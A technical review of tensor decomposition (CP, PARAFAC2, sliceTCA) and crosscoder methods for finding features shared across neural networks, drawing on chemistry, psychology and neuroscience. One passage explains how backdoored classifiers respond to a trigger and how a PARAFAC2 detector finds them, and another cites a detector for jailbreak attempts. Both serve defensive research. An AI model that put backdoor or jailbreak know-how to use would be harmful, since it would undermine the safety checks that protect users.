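A useful test also plants features that the method should not report as shared. One could exist in only one model. Another could activate on different inputs in different models, which would violate the CP formula. If the method returns a clean shared component for either one, a clean component in the real results is weak evidence of a shared feature. Success with planted features shows only that the method works for features of that kind, and real features may be different.

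### Null stacks

A null stack is an altered copy of the data in which the pattern of interest cannot exist. To test for shared features, one can shuffle the inputs into a different random order for each model. Each model keeps its own activations, but row 7 now refers to a different input in each slice, so strengths should no longer match across models. Any component that still looks shared is a false positive. The null stack also gives a chance level for congruence that suits the data better than a rule of thumb from psychology.

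Matches between neurons' average activations can survive the shuffle because an average is the same in any order, so it is best to subtract the averages within each model first. An unrestricted shuffle would also destroy any shared response to a token's position in the text, which would make the real stack look impressive by comparison even if the models shared little else. Shuffling only among tokens at the same position gives a stricter test.

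Bhatia and colleagues used a null comparison to test whether features were specific to one language or period rather than shared. They classified each feature by its decoder weights, which turn the shared code back into activations. They called a feature specific if these weights were at least four times as large for one language or period as for any other, and shared if the largest were at most four times the smallest. For the null crosscoder, they filled every position in a group with sentences drawn from the pooled data. The position for English might then contain a Turkish sentence, so no feature in this crosscoder can reflect a real difference between languages.

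The null crosscoder still needs training because it could learn specific features even when the positions don't differ systematically. The sentences in a group were similar in length and topic but weren't translations of each other, so a feature that encodes only the sentence in one position can reduce the error. Bhatia and colleagues required the real crosscoder to have at least twice as many specific features as the null. If it had fewer, they treated conclusions that depended on the distinction between shared and specific features as unsupported, but they didn't take the result as evidence that the languages or periods were the same.

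This rule is sensible, but a factor of two is lenient. If the real crosscoder had 200 specific features and the null had 100, about half of the 200 could be artefacts. *CHRONOLENS* reports no counts for the null, so it is unclear how far the real crosscoders exceeded it. The comparison also can't validate shared features, because pooling makes all the positions alike and features should then be shared across them. Validating shared features requires the shuffled stack.

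### Predicting a model left out of the fit

If features are shared, the Z and D estimated from some models should also describe a model left out of the fit. One can test this by fitting the stack without model k, then keeping Z and D fixed and choosing only the R weights in c_k that bring Z diag(c_k) Dᵀ closest to X_k. With thousands of inputs and neurons, X_k has far more entries than c_k has weights, so a good fit is unlikely to happen by chance.

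This can reveal errors that restarts miss. In the earlier example of a feature that moved from one token to another, the method fitted two checkpoints exactly with a unique but partly wrong pair of features. If the moving feature is absent from a third checkpoint, so that X₃ = [[0, 1], [0, 1]], the wrong pair leaves 10% of the sum of squared activations unexplained, even with the best weights, 0 and 0.6. The true second feature alone fits X₃ exactly.

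A low overall error isn't enough to show that a particular feature is shared, because the other features may account for most of the fit. Removing one feature and refitting the remaining weights shows how much that feature improves the fit to the model that was left out. If the error hardly changes, there is little evidence that the model has that feature.

The left-out model must also differ enough from the rest. A checkpoint is easy to predict when the ones just before and after it are near-copies, so it is better to leave out a whole stretch of training. Fine-tuned copies of one base model should be left out together, as Contreras did with each developer's models.

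The test is weaker for networks whose neurons don't match. We have to estimate a new D_k from some of the inputs and then predict the activations on the others. T is again unconstrained, so a successful prediction shows that the new network shares the space of strengths, but not that it shares the individual features.

### Intervening on the direction

Even a stable factor may have little connection with behaviour. Contreras's five factors replicated well between runs, yet the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of what the models did. For activations, a direct test is to change a feature's strength while the network is running and see whether the network's output changes as predicted. For a shared feature, this should work in every model that has it.

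Bhatia and colleagues removed features from some sentences and added them to others. They measured the effects on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, so the results do not show that the language models themselves used the features. They counted an effect only if it exceeded 95% of the effects of random directions of the same length.

Comparing a recovered direction with random directions is a weak test, because a mixture of two real features would easily pass it. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so it barely changes that feature. If two features are perpendicular, a direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each and should affect the behaviour linked to both. A stronger control is to rotate the recovered direction towards its neighbours, within the subspace they span, and repeat the experiment.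 If the rotated direction changes the predicted behaviour just as selectively, the result is evidence for the subspace but not for the particular feature.

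## Results in chemistry, psychology and neuroscience

The best evidence that CP can find the real components of a dataset comes from chemistry, where researchers can compare a recovered component with measurements of a pure substance. Psychologists and neuroscientists rarely have such a direct check, and their data fit the formula less well.

### Fluorescence spectra

Some molecules absorb light at one wavelength and emit it at a longer one. A fluorescence spectrometer illuminates a sample at one excitation wavelength after another and records how much light comes out at each emission wavelength. Each sample gives a matrix, so a set of samples gives a three-way array. The brightness of one kind of molecule is the product of three numbers: its concentration, how strongly it absorbs the excitation wavelength, and how much of its light it emits at the emission wavelength. The light from different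 kinds of molecule adds up, so

brightness_ijk = Σ_r emission_ir × excitation_jr × concentration_kr,

which is the CP formula. The multiplication has a physical basis. In a dilute solution, the light a substance absorbs is proportional to its concentration (Beer's law), and a molecule usually emits the same spectrum whatever wavelength excited it.

The standard demonstration uses the amino acids tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine. According to R Documentation's *Amino acids fluorescence data*, the dataset has five laboratory-made samples with different amounts of each, measured at 201 emission and 61 excitation wavelengths. Bro used these samples in a 1997 tutorial to show that CP can recover the spectra of pure substances from mixtures without any information about those spectra. If the spectra and concentrations are linearly independent, each k-rank is 3, and the sum of 9 is one more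 than Kruskal's condition requires. Two samples with sufficiently different proportions would be enough in principle.

JASCO's *Component Analysis of an Excitation-Emission Matrix of Water Samples Using PARAFAC Analysis* describes a similar test with known mixtures of tryptophan, humic acid and fulvic acid. The recovered spectra closely resembled those of the pure samples. JASCO makes the instruments and judged the similarity by eye, so this is weaker evidence than a measured error would be. The analysts also knew there were three ingredients and set R to 3.

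Even here, a component can be a mixture of substances. Humic and fulvic acid each contain many compounds from decayed plants and microbes. Since the test varied only the proportions of the three ingredients, all the compounds in the humic acid increased and decreased together, and CP returned one component for the whole mixture.

CP can measure known substances when unknown ones are present. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (2014) reports measurements of the same three amino acids in cell culture and human plasma, despite three unknown interfering substances. An ordinary calibration based on brightness at one pair of wavelengths would give estimates that are too high if an unknown substance also glowed there. With CP, extra components can account for the unknown light, much as they can for the private features of a network.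 The unknown substances can stay mixed with one another, as long as CP separates them from the amino acids.

Real spectra also contain light that doesn't fit the formula. In Rayleigh scattering, light bounces off the sample without changing wavelength, so it appears only where the emission and excitation wavelengths are equal. In the amino-acid data, the two ranges share 51 wavelengths, and the scattered light would form a diagonal line across them. A diagonal matrix with 51 non-zero entries has rank 51, so CP would need 51 components to reproduce a single physical effect. Chemists usually remove this part of the data before fitting. The tutorial *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC* limits the promise of identifying real substances to the ideal case where Beer's law holds, and warns of many practical hurdles in other cases.

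In these experiments, the chemist guarantees distinct weights by choosing the concentrations, and the product form follows from physics. In a stack of networks, by contrast, nobody can mix features into a checkpoint in chosen amounts, and no known law makes a feature change by the same factor on every input. The amino-acid data also have only three components for 61 excitation wavelengths, so the spectra can easily be linearly independent. Success in these experiments supports the eigenvector argument, but it is not evidence that CP works on features in superposition.

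### Matching components across studies of natural water

Around half of the straightforward applications of CP to real data published in 2011 and 2012 were studies of natural organic matter that used the fluorescence of water samples from sources such as rivers, lakes and the sea. Their results are less certain than those of the amino-acid experiments because nobody knows how many fluorescent compounds a sample contains, and there are no pure samples of most of them. Researchers give the components cautious names such as "humic-like" or "protein-like".

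Researchers can test such a component by checking whether other laboratories have found it too. OpenFluor, an online library that Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2014, collects the spectra of components from published studies. Each research group fits CP to its own samples, then searches the library for components with similar spectra. Two components usually count as a match if Tucker's congruence is at least 0.95 for both their excitation and emission spectra.

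A cut-off of 0.95 is still lenient for spectra, because most of them are broad, smooth and positive. Suppose two emission spectra are bell curves of the same width, with their peaks a distance δ apart. If σ is the standard deviation of each curve, their congruence is

φ = exp(−δ²/4σ²).

For two curves 100 nanometres wide at half their height, φ stays above 0.95 until their peaks are 19 nanometres apart. Two different compounds could easily have peaks that close. In 2019, Wünsch and colleagues proposed a stricter coefficient that subtracts penalties for differences in peak position and shape.

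The number of matches also depends on the size of the library. If an unrelated component has a 1% chance of matching each entry, it will match ten entries on average in a library of 1,000. A component with ten matches could therefore be common in nature or just have an ordinary-looking spectrum. Distinguishing the two requires comparing its match rate with the rate for unrelated spectra of similar width and smoothness.

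A component correctly matched across laboratories may still contain more than one compound. If two compounds come from the same source and break down at the same rate, each laboratory may find them as a single component. Still, the repeated finding shows that the pattern does not depend on one set of samples.

OpenFluor is the closest precedent for comparing components across many separately fitted models. The comparison depends on which axes the models share, and in OpenFluor they share two, because laboratories measure different water samples on the same excitation and emission wavelength scales. Separately trained networks can process the same inputs, but their neurons don't correspond, so researchers can usually compare only a feature's strength on each input. The factorial prompt design described earlier would give each feature two lists to compare, its responses to templates and its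 responses to entities. These lists would correspond to the excitation and emission spectra, and the neurons to the water samples. If researchers agreed on a standard set of templates and entities, they could build a similar library for networks of any size.

### Colours and hand movements

In psychology, the closest equivalent to a pure spectrum is a known difference between people. In 1959, C. E. Helm asked people with normal and deficient colour vision to judge how different coloured chips looked from each other. When researchers later applied INDSCAL to these judgements, it arranged the chips roughly in a circle, with one dimension running from red to green and another from blue to yellow. People with deficient colour vision had low weights on the red-green dimension. INDSCAL's input did not include who had deficient colour vision, so this result is an independent check on the direction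 of the axes.

Helm guaranteed some variation in the weights by recruiting both groups. But INDSCAL assumes perpendicular axes, which is plausible for two dimensions of colour but not for features in superposition.

Harshman and Lundy tested CP on data from an experiment about how the brain's two hemispheres control the hands. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere is usually more involved in language, and the right in spatial problems. Hampson and Kimura, who ran the experiment, wanted to know whether a spatial problem would shift movement towards the left hand even if the physical work stayed the same. They filmed 24 right-handed students arranging small blocks on a table. In some tasks the students made words from letter blocks, and in others they copied designs or pictures. Hampson counted 19 types of movement by each hand during one minute of each task.

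The resulting array has 38 kinds of movement, 24 people and seven tasks. Harshman and Lundy accepted a solution with two factors, which had the following weights in each task:

| Task | Type | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes | Verbal | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Crossword | Verbal | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Crossword with cues | Verbal | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Sequencing | Unclear | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| Jigsaw | Spatial | 0.95 | 1.17 |
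| Rotated figure | Spatial | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Figure reconstruction | Spatial | 0.76 | 1.78 |

Factor 1 consists mostly of right-hand movements. For placing a block, its weight is 3.75 for the right hand and −0.11 for the left. Factor 2 consists mostly of left-hand movements, and its weights for placing a block are 2.68 for the left hand and −1.48 for the right. Harshman and Lundy interpret the factors as the influence of the left and right hemispheres. Both factors mainly involve movements that help solve the task, as Hampson and Kimura had predicted, rather than movements such as tapping a finger on the table.

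An ordinary factor analysis could have rotated these two factors by 45 degrees. One rotated factor would describe how active both hands are, and the other how the activity is divided between them. The original and rotated pairs span the same space, but they suggest different mechanisms. CP selects the hemisphere factors because their patterns of movement stay more nearly constant across tasks while their strengths change. Harshman and Lundy add that the rotated pair seems inconsistent with what neuropsychologists know about motor control.

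This result depends on the differences between tasks. Relative to factor 1, factor 2 is five times as strong in figure reconstruction as in sequencing, but the ratio between the factors varies only from 0.56 to 0.58 across the three word tasks. With only those three tasks, small errors in the counts could have determined the answer.

The experiment was designed to produce distinct weights, but Harshman and Lundy had to assume that the tasks affected everyone's movements in proportion. They expected this to be only partly true, since some people habitually slide blocks and others lift them. The evidence is also weaker than the neat interpretation suggests, because the second factor replicated in only one of two split-half comparisons and the published analysis was not the first one. They first subtracted each movement's average over the tasks, as they normally recommend for psychological data.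 This gave too much prominence to personal habits, and a meaningful task effect appeared only in the third factor. They then tried the raw counts and got a clearer result. Their reason for using raw counts is that zero movements may be a natural baseline, but they made this choice after seeing the first solution.

The closest design for a network is to run one set of texts under different instructions. The experimenter can use many more than seven instructions and can check the proportions on thousands of texts.

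### When psychological data do not fit

Some psychological data fit the CP formula so poorly that the usual analysis fails. In a well-known example, 30 students rated 15 American television shows on 16 scales. With three components, CP gave a degenerate solution, in which large components nearly cancel each other. When Lundy and colleagues required the components to be perpendicular in one mode, they could interpret the three as humour, sensitivity and violence.

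Harshman and Lundy recommend this kind of constraint for most degenerate solutions, although it makes the fit somewhat worse. They attribute many such solutions to data in which the factors interact, as the Tucker decomposition allows, so that CP approximates the interactions with components that cancel. The constraint prevents the cancellation but doesn't remove the interactions from the data, so the solution may be interpretable but incorrect.

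The constraint also has to suit the weights. Two lists of mostly positive numbers can't be perpendicular unless they have almost no large entries in common. Requiring perpendicular strengths would therefore give spurious negative values to features that are active on many of the same inputs. For such cases, Harshman and Lundy suggest the milder constraint that the lists be uncorrelated.

Longitudinal studies of personality have the other common problem, object variation. Harshman and Lundy describe a 1981 study by Haan that followed personality from adolescence into middle age. Traits do not necessarily rise and fall in the same proportions for everyone, so Haan analyzed the covariances between traits at each age instead of the scores. As a result, the analysis could not give each person's scores on the factors. For checkpoints, the same approach would show that a feature had become more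 important during training, but not which inputs it was active on.

### Neurons, time and trials

Neuroscientists often record the same neurons over many repetitions of a task, so their data form an array indexed by neuron, time point within a trial, and trial. A given neuron index refers to the same neuron in every trial, as it does in every checkpoint of a single network.

*Application of Parallel Factor Analysis (PARAFAC) to electrophysiological data* analysed recordings from 16 electrodes in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat. The researchers measured how synchronised the signals were at each pair of electrodes. They showed the cat eight kinds of moving grating 63 times each: 21 times normally, 21 times while they cooled a higher visual area to deactivate it, and 21 times after it had warmed up again. The measurements formed a three-way array of electrode pairs, stimuli and repetitions.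 CP with four to six components showed which pairs became synchronised for which stimuli, and at what stage of the experiment.

Cooling gave the researchers some control over the weights, but two of their analysis choices made a clean result easier to get. They chose the largest number of components for which none were correlated, although real influences on the brain may well be correlated. They also checked the model by comparing odd and even trials, which alternate throughout the experiment, so any slow change in the recording affects both sets and could replicate along with the effects of interest.

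In 2018, Williams and colleagues brought CP to a wider audience in neuroscience under the name tensor component analysis (TCA). Each component has a pattern of neurons, a time course within the trial, and a weight for each trial. The model suits groups of neurons whose response follows the same time course on every trial but varies in strength. Williams and colleagues applied TCA to recordings from mice in a maze and from a monkey learning to control a brain-machine interface.

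They also analysed an artificial recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another and produce activity over time. The network learned to distinguish two kinds of noisy input. The neuron patterns separated the units by the kind of input they preferred, and the trial weights grew as the network learned. Because training changed the network between trials, the trials also formed a series of checkpoints, which makes this the closest of the neuroscience examples to a stack of network activations. It was an easy case, however, because the task required only one distinction, so a few components could describe most of what the network learned and superposition was unnecessary.

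Results from real brains are less complete. *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* applied TCA to 6,445 neural responses from the cerebellum of animals learning to respond to a cue. Four components accounted for about half the variance. The first peaked 200 milliseconds after the cue and was strongest when the animal responded correctly. The second peaked at 100 milliseconds and was strongest when the animal responded to the wrong cue.

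The modes of this array were time, trial type and neuron, with recordings from three stages of learning placed along one neuron axis. Individual neurons therefore did not have to match across stages, just as they need not match across networks in the factorial prompt design. The four trial types supplied the variation in weights. Networks would need many more conditions to separate thousands of features.

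### More than one kind of shared variation

TCA assumes that each component keeps its pattern of neurons and its time course on every trial. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that brain activity often keeps only one part of a component fixed. Their method, sliceTCA, makes each component the product of a vector and a matrix, instead of three vectors. There are three types, depending on which mode the vector belongs to. If time points correspond to inputs and trials correspond to models, all three have counterparts in a stack of activations:

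| Type of component | In brain recordings | In a stack of models |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-slicing | A fixed pattern of neurons, with a different time course on each trial | A fixed direction, with different strengths in each model |
| Time-slicing | A fixed time course, with a different pattern of neurons on each trial | Fixed strengths, with a different direction in each model |
| Trial-slicing | A fixed matrix of neurons and times, scaled up or down on each trial | A fixed matrix of inputs and neurons, scaled up or down in each model |

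The first row is object variation, and the second is the model for networks whose neurons don't match. A CP component belongs to all three types at once.

Pellegrino and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated brain area learning to respond to one stimulus and ignore another. The neurons receive a sensory signal with a fixed time course, but learning changes how strongly each neuron responds to it. They also receive an arousal-like signal that affects them in a fixed pattern but fluctuates unpredictably over time. Two sliceTCA components, one time-slicing and one neuron-slicing, describe the activity. TCA and PCA need many more components, even though the simulation is entirely linear.

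They found a similar problem in recordings of 182 neurons from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. They reduced the activity to 12 components with each of several methods, then tested how well the results predicted hand movement on single trials. Keeping fixed patterns of neurons gave worse predictions than the raw data. TCA did better, and trial-slicing components did better still. Neurons in the motor cortex fire in a sequence that depends on the direction of the reach. Sequences are difficult for CP for the same reason as scattered light in a fluorescence spectrum. If each neuron peaks at a different moment, the active entries form a diagonal line, which takes many rank-one terms to reproduce.

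The one added time-slicing component had a time course that peaked about 100 milliseconds before the movement began. Its activity before that point predicted the reach target, with an R² of 0.95 for straight reaches and 0.91 for curved ones. This is good evidence that the component represents preparation for the movement, because the method had no information about the targets.

In another dataset, from the cerebellum and cortex of mice, six sliceTCA components matched the performance of 18 TCA components. Comparing the number of components favours sliceTCA because its components are much larger, so a description with fewer of them is not necessarily simpler. For example, with 200 neurons, 100 time points and 300 trials, a TCA component has 600 numbers, while a neuron-slicing component has 30,200. Pellegrino and colleagues chose the number of components by testing on held-out data, which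 guards against overfitting.

The extra flexibility also removes the uniqueness that makes CP attractive. Pellegrino and colleagues identify two ways to change the components without changing the fit. One is the familiar matrix T, which can mix components of the same type. The other moves activity between types. Suppose that a neuron-slicing component has the fixed pattern a over neurons, and a trial-slicing component has the fixed weights b over trials. For any time course v, we can add the term

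a_n v_t b_k

to the first component and subtract it from the second. Both components keep their type and their sum is the same. The term that moves has rank one, so it is exactly the kind of term CP looks for.

To choose one answer, sliceTCA minimises the error, then two further measures in order. Pellegrino and colleagues prove that the result is unique if each step has a unique solution. By Harshman and Lundy's standard, this uniqueness is closer to PCA's than to CP's, because equally good fits are selected using the added measures. It makes the results reproducible, but it is evidence that the axes are real only if there is an independent reason to expect brain activity to minimise those measures.

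Before choosing a decomposition, a researcher can check which parts of the data stay fixed. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compared the simplicity of brain recordings along each mode. All the visual cortex datasets were simplest along the neuron mode, meaning that a few patterns of neurons described them well, while all the motor cortex datasets were simplest along the condition mode. In idealised linear models, data are simplest along the neuron mode when neurons reflect something outside the population, such as an image, and along the condition mode when the population generates its own activity.

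The same check would take little compute on a stack of activations whose neurons match. If R features have the same directions in every model, placing the activation matrices on top of one another gives a matrix of rank at most R. If the features have the same strengths in every model, placing the matrices side by side also gives a rank of at most R. CP requires both, so a much higher rank in either arrangement would show that R components are too few or that the formula is wrong. Passing both checks would not establish CP, because data with a Tucker structure would also pass. Under superposition, R is larger than the number of neurons, n, so the first check always passes because a matrix with n columns has rank at most n.

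## Results in neural networks

Artificial networks are much easier to record than brains because researchers can record every neuron, repeat an input exactly, and run the same inputs through hundreds of networks. But few have applied tensor decompositions to activations, and most who did wanted to classify networks or prompts rather than identify features. Research on shared features relies mainly on sparsity instead.

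### Tensor decompositions of activations

In an early attempt, Saini and Papalexakis's *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization* (2018) analysed all the layers of an image classifier together. The layers had to share one matrix of strengths for the images, but each layer had its own directions. As in a stack of networks with unmatched neurons, this leaves T free. The main finding was that better-trained networks generally needed more components for the same fit. T has no effect on the error, so it doesn't affect this finding, but the paper's pictures of individual components depend on T.

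Hossain and Oates (2024), in *TEN-GUARD*, used PARAFAC2 to find backdoored image classifiers. A backdoored classifier behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small white patch, and then gives an answer that the attacker chose. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the same example images through every network and keep the activations of the final layer.
2. Apply a random projection, so that networks of different widths give matrices of the same size.
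3. Fit PARAFAC2 with one slice per network. The networks share the strengths on the images, but each has its own weights and directions.
4. For each component, correlate its directions between every pair of networks.
5. Label a network as backdoored if it correlates significantly with at least one backdoored network.

Step 3 relies on the directions being free to vary. *Tracing Network Evolution Using the PARAFAC2 Model* (2019) uses the same freedom to let brain networks change from one time window to the next.

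Hossain and Oates trained 450 classifiers of handwritten digits and 550 of small photographs, about half of them with backdoors. They also used 1,200 networks from a public competition on backdoor detection. PARAFAC2 detected backdoors with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.92 across eight test sets. Independent vector analysis, which extends ICA to several datasets at once, scored between 0.78 and 0.91, and was one to six percentage points behind PARAFAC2 on every set. Some of these margins are tiny. On one set of 38 networks, PARAFAC2 classified 33 correctly (0.87) and independent vector analysis 32 (0.84). K-Arm, the strongest existing detector they tested, came within two points of PARAFAC2 on every test set but took about eight to ten times as long.

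Hossain and Oates attribute PARAFAC2's advantage over independent vector analysis partly to the uniqueness of its decomposition, but detection accuracy doesn't test whether the components are unique. If backdoored networks share a subspace, mixtures of the components in that subspace could also correlate across networks. The methods also differed in preprocessing as well as decomposition, because only independent vector analysis used data that PCA had reduced to ten dimensions.

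In step 4, the detector also needs coordinates that already correspond across networks, because rotating one network's coordinates would change its correlations with the others but leave the PARAFAC2 fit unchanged. Coordinates may correspond in a final layer with one neuron per class, if every network uses the same projection, but they would not in the hidden layers of separately trained networks.

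In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) fitted CP to arrays indexed by prompt, token and hidden dimension. They then used the prompt factors as inputs to a classifier that detects attempts to bypass a language model's safety training.

### What a crosscoder's objective determines

Crosscoders pursue the goal of this report's central proposal, a common set of features for several models, but they use sparsity to choose the features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give the standard objective. Let x_k be the activations of model k on one input. The crosscoder computes a single code for all the models,

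z = ReLU(Σ_k E_kᵀx_k + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations as

x̂_k = D_k z + b_k.

Training adjusts the encoders E_k, the decoders D_k and the constants b and b_k to minimise

Σ_k ‖x_k − x̂_k‖² + Σ_k Σ_r z_r ‖d_kr‖,

where d_kr is the direction of feature r in model k. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features.

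Reordering the features has no effect on this loss. Neither does doubling a feature's strength and halving its directions, as long as we halve them in every model. The ratio between a feature's direction lengths in two models therefore survives rescaling, and researchers use it to measure sharing. For two models, the relative decoder norm is

‖d_2r‖ / (‖d_1r‖ + ‖d_2r‖).

It is near 0 for a feature that only model 1 has, near 1 for one that only model 2 has, and 0.5 for one that both use equally.

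For a general T, the reconstruction error is just as invariant as in the joined matrix of the earlier section on unmatched neurons. Only the penalty and the ban on negative strengths can rule T out, and they don't always select the features that CP would. Take the two-feature stack again, with X₁ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and X₂ = [[2, 2.5], [0, 0.5]], and leave out the constants. CP's unique answer has strengths (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the two inputs. The penalty for this answer, summed over both inputs, is

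1 × (√2 + 2√2) + 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 7.24.

Treating each input as its own feature costs less:

1 × (√5 + √10.25) + 1 × (1 + 0.5) = 6.94.

Both fit exactly, so crosscoder training would select the second. A limit on the number of active features would also select it, because it needs only one per input. The first feature now points along (1, 2) in one model and (2, 2.5) in the other, a difference that a crosscoder allows but CP does not. With relative decoder norms of 0.59 and 0.33, both features would usually count as shared.

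With millions of inputs, a crosscoder can't give each its own feature, so real cases are less extreme. Still, Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis that found sparse dictionary objectives, including those of crosscoders, to be non-identifiable. They add that such results apply to specified models and don't prove that every trained dictionary fails in this way.

The penalty can also distort the measure of sharing. Suppose only one feature is active on an input, and its true contribution to a model's activations has size p*. With the loss as written, the best reconstructed size p minimises (p* − p)² + p, so p = p* − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Contributions of 1 and 0.5 in two models therefore shrink to 0.5 and 0. The feature's relative decoder norm falls from 0.33 to 0, so a feature that both models have appears to belong to only one.

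*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the penalty for this reason. Its crosscoders use BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest strengths across a batch of inputs. It also extends the measure of sharing to M models by giving each model a share of every feature. If all the models use a feature equally, each has a share of 1/M. A model dominates a feature if its share is above one half.

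### Crosscoders across checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders to follow grammatical features through the training of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three language models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in accuracy or activations. For Pythia, one set consisted of the checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and trained on activations from the middle layer.

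They wanted to know when a feature mattered for a task, which the length of its direction doesn't show. The main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each checkpoint, they estimated how much deleting the feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They divided each effect by the sum of the effects over all checkpoints to get the feature's relative indirect effect.

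The features that mattered most for Pythia changed during training. At 1 billion tokens, many responded to word fragments, such as "-ans". By 286 billion, more of them responded to grammatical classes, such as prepositions and plural nouns. One feature for plural nouns describing people had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the three checkpoints, so it became important between the first and the second. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early features were often specific to one language. Later, some responded to the same concept or construction in several languages, such as relative pronouns in English, French and Arabic. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of their important features with the other languages.

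Some individual histories are harder to trust. A feature for the word fragment "man" had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three checkpoints. The model may have stopped using the feature and then started again, or the crosscoder may have divided the middle checkpoint's activations differently, so that other features served the same role. Bayazit and colleagues note that features shared by only the first and last checkpoints were generally less interpretable.

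Retraining would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers trained crosscoders with three random seeds but compared their reconstruction quality, not the features they learned. Single-model SAEs can reconstruct activations well and still learn different features, so this comparison is not evidence that the histories are reproducible.

Checkpoints share a neuron axis, so the trained decoders can also be used to check the CP formula with little computation. The crosscoder lets a feature's directions differ across the three checkpoints, but CP requires them to be parallel. The cosines between them would show how many features meet this requirement. Even if all of them did, three checkpoints would be too few to make 16,384 features unique without sparsity, because the generic limit of (n − 1)(K − 1) is 4,094 for Pythia 1B, with n = 2,048 neurons per layer and K = 3 checkpoints.

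### Crosscoders across architectures

To compare separately trained models, researchers trained an SAE for each model and then matched the features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired the features whose activations correlated most highly on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired features were arranged in a similar geometry in the two models. In middle layers, the similarity was well above that of random pairs.

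However, they kept only pairs of features whose top-activating tokens shared at least one keyword, and they removed features for punctuation and spaces. These filters raised the scores considerably, so the result applies to the features that match well and doesn't show how much of each dictionary the models share. Their measures are also unaffected by rotations, and they present the result as a similarity between spaces, which can hold even if the SAEs have learned different features.

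In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with a version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained further. The models divide text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched positions where both models had processed the same text, then trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations.

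A standard crosscoder favours shared features because a feature that reduces the error in both models lowers the loss more. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89, measured towards Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The features for model A cannot contribute to the reconstruction of model B.

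They tested this design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also generally produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts placed in the wrong group. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

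To measure exclusivity in the real models without relying on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They added the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved groups received the highest exclusivity score more often than features that a standard crosscoder had marked as exclusive. Shared features scored almost the same in both crosscoder designs.

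The exclusive features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected. This is much better evidence than a feature's group, because the researchers set the size of each group in advance, reserving 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features in the main comparison of Llama and Qwen. But steering a feature in this way can't rule out that it is a mixture of related features.

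*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also concludes that standard crosscoders overestimate sharing. It compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder classified 18,940 features as shared, but for many of them, the cosine similarity between the directions in the two models was near zero.

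Those cosines are weak evidence if the two models were trained separately, because the models' neurons would not correspond and even a perfectly shared feature would probably have a cosine near zero. A group of features that the researchers had set aside as shared did have cosines near 1, but according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, this design forces such features to use the same decoder weights in both models. Unmatched neurons are a less likely explanation for the few features with cosines near −1, since such values would almost never arise by chance.

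### One dictionary for several language models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The method scales the encoders' codes to equal length, adds them, and activates the features with the highest totals for all four models. Half the time during training, it selects the active features using only one randomly chosen model's code, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The loss includes a term for reconstructing each model's activations from every other model's code.

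The baselines were separate SAEs and three other shared dictionaries. USAE and SPARC are earlier methods developed for image models and for combining images with text. The table gives the fraction of variance each method explained. For SharedSAE and SPARC, active features were selected separately for each model.

| Dictionary | Average of four models | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.868 |
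| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

Sharing a dictionary reduced SharedSAE's accuracy only slightly. The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder are due in large part to Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale. Scaling the votes is meant to prevent such differences from determining which features are active.

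Ognev and colleagues measured whether the models used the features in the same way. When each model selected 128 features independently, all four selected about 59 of the same features for an average token. The median correlation between a feature's strengths in two models was 0.785, about 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs whose features the researchers matched afterwards. Correlations between models were weaker for what the features do, at 0.52 for scores of what a feature responds to and 0.48 for scores of its effect on the output.

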